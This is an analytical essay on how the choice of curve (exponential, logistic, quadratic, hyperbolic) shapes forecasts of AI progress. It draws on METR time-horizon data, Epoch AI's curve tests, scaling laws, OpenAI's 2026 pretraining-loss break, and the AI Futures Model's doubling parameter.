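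Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper first among its examples of misidentified S-curves. The logistic curve's ceiling deserves that criticism, but the exponential was no more accurate at first. For both Claude models, the logistic was slightly closer to the measured horizon, because it followed the steep rise of 2025 while the exponential averaged growth over six years. The exponential became the more accurate of the two later in 2026, but neither curve predicted the speed-up, and by November the exponential was still too low by a factor of 3.6.

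Ge and colleagues also wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They called continued exponential growth plausible. That caveat applies to the plateau, but not to their statement that the data failed to support exponential growth even in the short term, which rested on the comparison of errors in minutes.

### Multiplying two S-curves

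Ge and colleagues had a second model, which gives a reason to expect a slowdown. They split an AI model's ability into a base, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and reasoning, which comes from later training to work through problems step by step. Each follows a logistic over time. In simplified form,

horizon = base × (1 + c · reasoning),

where *c* is a constant and the reasoning term counts only for models that have it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first. The fitted base had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. In their reading, the base was levelling off just as reasoning took over, and the two together looked exponential.

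The paper proves a more general result about the product of several logistic S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last. Its percentage growth rate is the sum of the curves' growth rates, which all fall over time, so it can only fall too. METR's trend sped up in 2024, so the theorem alone does not describe the data. The fitted model can speed up because its reasoning term arrives late.

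Ge and colleagues' model agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026, when both were near five hours, and then levelled off. By November, horizons were several times longer. The model's central idea may still be right, because it matches the earlier example of storage devices, where growth continued only as long as a new design arrived on time. Ge and colleagues say that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning follows, and that answering this takes knowledge of the field. Their date for the slowdown was the weak part, because they estimated reasoning's inflection point from little more than a year of reasoning models, all released before that point.

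### Same fit, different decades

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used the results of individual tasks to compare four curves for how AI ability changes over time. The method, which comes from school testing, estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do. The quadratic and the power law both turned out to give faster than exponential growth. The fourth curve is an S-curve with a ceiling.

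All four fitted METR's revised data about equally well. The next table gives the average date at which each reaches two very long horizons, with 95% ranges. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the second horizon, 125 years, as a threshold for automated coding.

| Path of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
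| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| With a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The exponential and quadratic curves reach 125-year tasks 31 months apart. If a typical error is about a quarter of the width of a 95% range, it is about seven months for the exponential and 11 for the quadratic. By the criterion, the choice of curve decides this forecast, even leaving out the S-curve, which never reaches 125-year tasks. Moss warns that all the ranges are too narrow because they treat human completion times as exact, but they would have to be about three times as wide to change the answer.

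A METR researcher objected that the other curves would fit the earlier trend badly, since METR has data back to GPT-2. Moss added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, but none matched the visible kink in the data around 2024. Moss also tried a hyperbolic curve. The data hardly changed the date at which Moss had assumed the curve would reach infinity, so they contained almost no information about that date.

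The scores behind "equally well" come from leaving out individual results and predicting them from the rest, including results from later models. They therefore measure how well a curve describes the record rather than how well it would have forecast.

### Eight curves scored on later models

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tests how well eight curves forecast AI progress. It fits each curve to the data available at a past date and scores the forecast mainly by its error on models released within the next six months. The table lists the curves, where *y* is the measure of ability, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants. For METR's data, *y* is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line again means exponential growth.

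| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt | Exponential |
| Two lines | One for reasoning models, one for the others | Two exponentials |
| Broken line | One line, or two joined at a break | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slightly superexponential |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Superexponential |
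| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Superexponential |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures of AI progress, which were METR's time horizons; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best forecasts came from fitting two lines, one of them for reasoning models. That line started higher and rose about two to three times as fast as the other. Several superexponential curves forecast almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

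On WeirdML, a single line fit the results best, with no sign of acceleration. One possible explanation is that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not concentrated on in training. Another is that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is limited to the kinds of work that companies trained for, mostly programming and mathematics.

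Epoch AI's test compares steady growth with accelerating growth, but it provides little evidence for or against a logistic curve. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and Epoch AI restricted several of them so that they could speed up but not slow down. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because it has a separate line for reasoning models. Nobody could have drawn that line in 2023, when no such models existed, but Epoch AI chose its candidate curves knowing that reasoning models had changed the trend.

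Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both separated progress in reasoning from the progress that came before it. They drew opposite conclusions because Epoch AI assumed that reasoning follows a straight line, while Ge and colleagues assumed that it follows an S-curve.

### Six months, two years and five years

The criterion requires an estimate of the error within one curve, and METR's record is long enough for a rough one. From the end of March 2019 to the end of March 2026, the longest horizon grew by yearly factors of 1, 4.5, 4, 9, 1.6, 6 and 13. If it follows Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the typical yearly shock is a factor of 2.5, far larger than for any of the technologies in the earlier examples. Putting that shock into their formula gives the last column of the table.

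The first spread compares the exponential and logistic fitted to the 15 models, starting from November 2025. The second compares Moss's exponential with a quadratic drawn through Moss's crossing dates, both starting from the same level at the end of 2025. All entries are factors.

| Lead time | Spread: exponential and logistic | Spread: quadratic and exponential | Exponential's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
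| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 7.7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 5 years | 340 | 1,200 | 27 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a forecast six months ahead, because the rival forecasts differ by 20% to 30% and the next measurement could easily be off by a factor of two. A forecast five years ahead depends heavily on the curve.

The two-year forecast is a close call, and the answer depends on how much one trusts the recent trend. Moss's 95% range for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, implies a typical error of only about 1.4 after two years if the trend holds. By that standard, the curve already decides the two-year forecast. But the trend has not held so far. The exponential fitted to the 15 models was wrong by a factor of 3.6 after one year, close to the 3.3 that the random walk gives for that lead time. (The logistic meets the first condition of the criterion only for models since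 2024, where both curves stay within about a factor of two of the measurements. On the full record, the exponential fits far better.)

A single noisy measurement can greatly change a forecaster's opinion. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours in February, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although the tasks had changed in between.

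Checking longer-range forecasts will require much longer tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it had to add new ones for the November update. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they will reach about 86 hours in May 2027 and 2,700 hours in November 2028. To confirm the 2,700-hour figure, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person more than a year of full-time work, and it would have to know how long they take.

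## Does the shape of AI progress depend on the scale it is measured on?

METR's time horizon is one scale for AI ability among several, and the same progress can have a different shape on each. Suppose that the ability of the best AI model rises by one unit a year, from −2 to 2. An index of ability is then a straight line. Suppose also that each unit multiplies the time horizon by 2.7 (the number *e*), and that the chance of answering a test question depends on the gap between the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

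chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

The table follows these models on three tests, whose questions have difficulties of −4, 0 and 4.

| Year | Ability index | Time horizon | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 8 minutes | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | −1 | 22 minutes | 95% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 hour | 98% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 hours | 99.3% | 73% | 4.7% |
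| 5 | 2 | 7.4 hours | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |

On the hard test, progress looks exponential, with scores rising by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7 each year. Scores on the medium test follow an S-curve with its inflection point in year 3, and on the easy test progress slows from the start.

A forecaster who calls progress linear and one who calls it exponential may therefore be making the same forecast on different scales. But the scale affects the forecast when people extend whichever trend looks straight. A straight line through the last two scores on the medium test gives 103% in year 6, when the model would score 95%.

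### A quantity without a unit

AI ability has no unit like the kilogram, which is the same amount of weight on a cat as on a horse. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not whether going from a score of 10% to 20% took more new ability than going from 80% to 90%.

The ECI gets around this by assuming a formula for the score. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability *C* and each benchmark's difficulty *D* together, taking the score to be 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. These distances come from the logistic curve, which statisticians use mainly by convention. Under another S-shaped curve, ½ + arctan(C − D)/π, the same five scores on the medium test would imply yearly steps of 1.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.7,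 meaning that progress slowed and later sped up.

Data from many benchmarks can favour one curve of progress over another, but only if scores on every benchmark rise with ability along the same curve, apart from differences in difficulty and sharpness. Otherwise, the scores give little more than the order of the models. Pretraining loss has a similar problem, because nothing fixes how much ability a given fall in loss adds.

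The choice of tasks can also change the shape of the curve. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. The two scales may share a flaw, so their agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that the choice of tasks explains the acceleration. Benchmark designers were turning to mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models, and the best models METR tested were moving from very short tasks to longer ones. If the newer tasks separate models more sharply than the scales allow for, steady progress would seem to speed up on both.

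People who prefer the time horizon reply that task length has a practical meaning that an index lacks. Employers pay for work by the hour, and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. Cotra considers the time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

Hours measure task length, but they don't necessarily measure ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of 1.3, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Doublings give the more believable answer, but a trend that is exponential in hours becomes a straight line when measured in doublings.

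### Is every tenfold step equally hard?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They fitted a flexible curve that could bend but never fall, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which is why AI progressed through that range so easily. Elsewhere, it rises in nearly a straight line. A model whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has therefore become only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any length.

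To check their curve, they grouped similar tasks into families, hid about a fifth of the families at a time, and predicted the results on the hidden tasks. Their curve beat a straight-line method on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and their curve put some of those models' horizons outside METR's 95% ranges. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

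Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The match is closer than for their own improved horizons. METR's chart is thus very nearly a chart of ability on a scale like the ECI's, and the progress becomes exponential when the axis is labeled in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

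The link between task length and difficulty matters most for long-range forecasts. The tasks Nguyen and Fithian analysed stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer ones should continue the straight line. If ability keeps rising at the rate that now doubles the horizon every 3.6 months, the horizon would double every 1.8 months if each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours added half as much difficulty as before, and every 7.2 months if it added twice as much. A forecast of when AI will do month-long tasks therefore needs two curves, one for ability over time and one for difficulty over task length.

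Outside software, human time may predict difficulty poorly. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Half the time, or four times out of five?

METR's horizons depend on yet another curve, which describes how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR uses a logistic for this, running over the logarithm of task length instead of over time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

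1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β measures how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then h/4^(1/β). With β at 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was only about a tenth, or roughly 70 minutes compared with 12 hours.

In March 2026 METR tested how much the logistic curve affects its estimates. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible. A few of them make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises the strongest models' 50% horizon and lowers their 80% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

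METR tried about ten other ways of fitting success rates, including curves with thicker tails and simple moving averages. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic with the same slope for every model best predicted held-out results. It put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours for 50% success and about 1.6 hours for 80%. Errors in the human task times also seem to inflate the newest 50% horizons. METR's rough correction would lower them by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

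These corrections hardly affect the overall trend. At one doubling every four months, a 35% cut equals about two and a half months of progress. If the full cut applied to the newest model but not to one from two years earlier, the doubling time between them would rise from 4 months to about 4.5.

The choice of success curve matters more when the user needs high reliability. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by programming. It calls the logistic curve "a convenient functional form" and compares it with a curve on which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves rank the AI models in much the same order and give horizons of similar magnitude. But for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes under exponential decay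 and 19 seconds under the logistic with the slope for Opus 4.6.

"80% success" can also mean two things. A model might succeed 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or on a task of that length picked at random. Suppose it has an 80% chance on the typical one-hour task, and half of one-hour tasks are two units easier than that and half are two units harder. Its chances are then 97% and 35%, which average 66%. For it to succeed on 80% of randomly picked tasks, they would have to be shorter than an hour.

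Moss calculated both versions and concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold. METR staff read the figures for Opus 4.5 off Moss's chart.

| Model | METR's 80% horizon | Moss, typical task | Moss, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | About 110 minutes | About 5 minutes |

METR's staff replied that their method is closer to the random-task version. They fit the success rate across all tasks of each length, hard and easy, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Moss agreed that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the typical version, but doubted it was the random-task version either.

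A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also for randomly chosen tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss's were so short because the time a human needs for many tasks is only an estimate. Errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty, and people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks. Moss's model defines the horizon the same way as the statistician's but puts recent 80% horizons at about an eighth of METR's figure, so the level of the 80% horizon is far less certain than the trend.

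Moss estimates that the definition shifts forecasts by no more than about a year. But on the exponential path, Moss's own dates for one-month tasks are 20 months apart, February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones. Switching from the exponential to the quadratic path moves the typical date by only 12 months. For 125-year tasks, the choice of path matters more, shifting the date by 34 months, compared with 20 for the definition.

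### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam attributes the gap between benchmark horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google partly to automatic scoring, which favours clear-cut tasks. Besides giving the ratios of 33 and 41, Naam compares the internal horizons with that of the best models of 1 September 2026. Those models have an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, converted from ECI scores. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

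Such short horizons seem to contradict OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works under human direction, and someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports further figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

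That 46% suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours inside OpenAI, about a tenth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured for the best public model. This tenfold gap is large, but much smaller than a 133-fold gap.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the conversion. Naam's 26.7 hours is an estimate for 80% success, yet it almost equals the longest 50% horizon METR had measured two months later. With the slopes METR found for Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 2.6 to 5.2 hours, which is 13 to 26 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

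Naam responds to three objections. One is that the ECI may not be the right measure, an objection the calculation above supports. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that OpenAI's and Google's staff are working with weaker models than the best available. This could partly explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not the lower ratios of 33 and 41, which compare internal results with benchmark estimates for matching models.

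The last objection is that some of the tasks researchers give to agents are impossible. On the success curve for Opus 4.6, making one task in ten impossible at every length lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8, and the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 22. If one task in five were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. The 80% figures that Naam relies on are therefore the most sensitive to this problem.

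Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work can't explain the slower growth. But four months is a short record, and OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks. The October success rate may therefore reflect harder work than the June rate, even among tasks of the same length.

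Neither horizon measures how much AI speeds up research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

### Which claims survive a change of scale?

If two scales rank every model in the same order, one is a stretched version of the other. Let the horizon be h = g(a), where *a* is ability and *g* is any function that always rises. With one dash for a rate of change and two for the change in that rate,

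h″ = g″(a)·(a′)² + g′(a)·a″.

Even if ability rises at a constant rate (a″ = 0), the first term can make the horizon's growth speed up or slow down. Most claims about shape depend on *g*, unlike claims about order and timing.

| Claim | Survives a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is ahead of Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| AI first completed this task in March | Yes |
| One company is six months behind another | Yes |
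| Progress has stopped | Yes, unless the test has run out of harder questions |
| Progress is exponential | No |
| Progress is slowing | No |
| This year's advance was twice last year's | No |

"Exponential" can still correctly describe the time horizon, as long as the speaker names the scale. The internal results at OpenAI and Google come from different tasks, so a model could be better at METR's tasks and worse at a company's research. Changing the scale would not reconcile those results.

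Only part of the criterion for whether the curve decided a forecast depends on the scale. Once a forecaster has fitted two curves, switching between hours, doublings and index points doesn't change whether one forecast falls outside the other's error range, because the values stay in the same order. But the scale can change whether the curves fit the past equally well, as the dispute over measuring errors in minutes or logarithms showed.

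A forecast date is clear only if the forecast describes the task clearly. On Moss's exponential path, requiring success on 80% of randomly chosen one-month tasks instead of 50% delays the date by about two years. Also counting successes that needed human help, as OpenAI does, would give an earlier date under either standard.

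## Do forecasts of AI built on causes avoid choosing a curve?

Forecasts of AI built on causes replace a single curve over time with a chain of causes, but someone still has to choose an equation for each link. They are the usual response to the problems with trend curves, because they model what drives progress instead of extending a line through its results. Forecasters have tried two main approaches. One starts from inputs, above all the computing power used in training. The other describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

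### From computing power to loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is its loss on that word. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

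A scaling law relates this loss to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes:

L = E + K·C^(−γ).

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is compute, and *K* and γ are constants. *E* is the floor on the loss, which exists because nobody could predict human text perfectly. Apart from the floor, the formula is Wright's law with compute in place of cumulative production.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted power laws in which the loss keeps falling toward zero as compute grows. In their fit, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11%. They advised using most of a larger compute budget for a bigger model and little for more text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The table shows what each study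 recommended for a compute budget a thousand times larger.

| Study | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | ×155 | ×6.5 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | ×32 | ×32 |

Hoffmann's group tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Training Chinchilla took about the same compute as training Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

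Both groups used power laws, so the type of curve was not the main reason for the conflicting advice. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and traced the difference to the earlier group's experiments, which had omitted part of each model's compute and used training settings that worsened the smallest models' results. These errors were smaller for larger models, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

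The floor matters more for a long-range forecast. With the constants that Hoffmann's group published, the curve with a floor gives a loss of 2.60 at 10²⁰ operations and 2.14 at 10²². A power law without a floor stays within 1% of that curve over this range. At 10²⁴ operations, the power law gives a loss of 1.75 and the curve with a floor gives 1.91. Reaching 1.75 on the curve with a floor would take about 4,900 times that much compute.

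The floor is as hard to estimate as a ceiling. Hoffmann's group estimated it at 1.69. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same formula to data they had read off one of the original charts and got 1.82. With the original constants, the formula predicts that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would reach 1.80, which is below the second estimate of the floor.

Researchers have also tested rival formulas by extrapolation. In 2022 Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and two colleagues at Google fitted several formulas to small training runs and scored them on larger ones, because the best-fitting formula often did not give the best forecasts. Ethan Caballero and colleagues then added a power law that can bend at one or more points. It gave the best extrapolation on about 70% of the image tasks and three-quarters of the language tasks in the Google group's collection. But researchers can't use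 such a formula to locate a sharp bend that lies beyond the data.

Scaling laws had one impressive success when OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before it finished training the model. It fitted a power law with a floor to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. However, all those runs followed the same training method, and OpenAI already knew how much compute it was going to use, so it only had to forecast the effect of more compute.

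### A break in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

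A fixed scaling law predicts the opposite bend. If compute grows at a constant rate *g*, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks exponentially with time, by the same substitution that Sahal used for Wright's law. The yearly fall in loss is then

γ · g · (L − E),

which gets smaller as the loss approaches the floor. For the fall to become seven times as large, the growth rate of compute would have to rise at least sevenfold, or the constants of the law would have to change because developers had found better training methods.

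How surprising a sevenfold rise would be depends on the old rate. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow at least 128-fold a year. If it had been growing by 20% a year, about 3.6-fold a year would be enough. OpenAI's chart doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

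Some evidence suggests that the old rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the gains resumed with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains this by suggesting that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used computing power it already had for a few successively larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, which appeared around the time of the break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

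The main rival explanation is that AI had begun to speed up the research itself. This explains the start of the break less convincingly than what followed, because much of the research behind a model released in February or March 2026 must date from 2025, when AI agents could do far less. AI assistance is a more plausible cause by the autumn. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki expects that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027.

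Measurement problems could also have exaggerated the break. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The change could have made the earlier years look flatter than they were, but it can't explain a fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

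Data from a second company, Anthropic, help a little. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to METR's reading, reported in the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The break is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. gw's explanation would predict a weaker break at a company that had not stalled, but the apparent acceleration at both companies suggests that a backlog at OpenAI is not the full explanation. Larger runs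 are unlikely to be the main cause at Anthropic, because Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train and that better algorithms have dominated recent progress.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If the new rate lasts, OpenAI's loss will fall by another 0.31 in two years. If the backlog is now used up and progress returns to its average since 2022, roughly 0.045 a year, the loss will fall by about 0.09. These forecasts differ by a factor of 3.4. By comparison, Techkoll reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from fourfold to tenfold, a factor of 2.5, depending on how one fits the trend. The scaling law doesn't help to choose between the two forecasts, because they differ over how compute and training methods will change.

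### Better methods need a curve too

Forecasters usually account for better methods by multiplying compute by an efficiency factor. The product, "effective compute", is how much compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. In 2024 Epoch AI used this idea to separate the effects of compute and better methods on progress in 231 language models. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months.

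That estimate assumes that efficiency grows exponentially, so a forecaster who uses it to predict loss has put an exponential in time back into the model. The curve now describes efficiency instead of ability, but a long-range forecast depends on it just as heavily.

The next step, converting loss into something that people care about, is the weakest in the chain. Lorica's example is two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage, as Kaplan explains, although it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

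The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but the ECI and METR's own capability index stayed on theirs. In a note of 5 December that Techkoll describes, Kinniment, Shetty and a colleague at METR suggest this happened because models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and the balance between progress in that skill and progress in loss has varied over the history of OpenAI's models. The capability indices let models write at length, so they reflect both.

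This is a hypothesis from a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If it is right, the steady rise of the indices came from two unsteady sources that happened to contribute at different times, much like the storage devices in the earlier example. Forecasting ability from inputs would then require curves for compute, efficiency, loss as a function of both, and the gains from later training. Only the curve for loss has done well when tested by extrapolation.

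### When each doubling gets easier

The best-known feedback forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research judgment is. AI and human researchers together then raise efficiency, which increases effective compute. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

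The model uses METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute automating coding requires. The estimate depends on an assumption about how hard it is to keep lengthening the horizon. A parameter, here called *r*, sets how much growth in effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs relative to the doubling before. At 0.92, each doubling needs 8% less growth than the last, and at 1 they all need the same amount. Raising *r* from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from 2034 to after 2045.

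A little algebra shows why so small a change matters. Suppose for simplicity that effective compute grows steadily, so that *r* applies directly to time. If the first doubling takes *D* months, the next takes D·r, the one after that D·r², and so on. With *r* below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time T = D/(1 − r), and the horizon follows

H = H₀ / (1 − t/T)^q, where q = ln 2 / (−ln r).

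This is a hyperbolic curve, the type that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population. The power in their curve was 0.99, while the power *q* in this one is 8.3 when *r* = 0.92. When *r* = 1 the curve is an exponential, and when *r* is above 1 growth keeps slowing without reaching a ceiling.

The next table starts from METR's November 2026 figures, a horizon of 27 hours that doubles in 3.6 months, and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

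| Horizon | r = 0.92 | r = 1 | r = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 9 months | 9.5 months | 10 months |
| 125 years of work | 30 months | 47 months | 79 months |
| Infinite | 45 months | Never | Never |

The value of *r* hardly affects the forecast for month-long tasks. For 125-year tasks, raising *r* from 0.92 to 1 adds 17 months to the forecast, more than the typical errors of seven and 11 months that Moss's ranges implied for single curves. With *r* at 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite before the exponential curve reaches 125 years. The time until the horizon becomes infinite depends only on *D* and *r*, so a lower starting horizon would not delay it.

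The modellers have two main arguments for a value below 1. First, an AI that could do every task people can, however long the task takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible at some finite level of ability, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. Second, they expect that doubling the length of a task requires fewer new skills when the task is already long. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, while moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require learning something new.

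Neither argument establishes the value of *r*. The first shows that the curve eventually bends upwards, but not that it has started to. The second could fail if AI needs practice on long tasks, because each attempt would take longer and the AI would learn less per hour. METR objects that there is little data on the parameter. Its record from GPT-2 to November 2026 contains about 16 doublings in 93 months, and a constant *r* of about 0.945 would bring the doubling time down to its present 3.6 months. But two exponentials, with one change of pace in 2024, also describe this record, and *r* equals 1 before and after the change.

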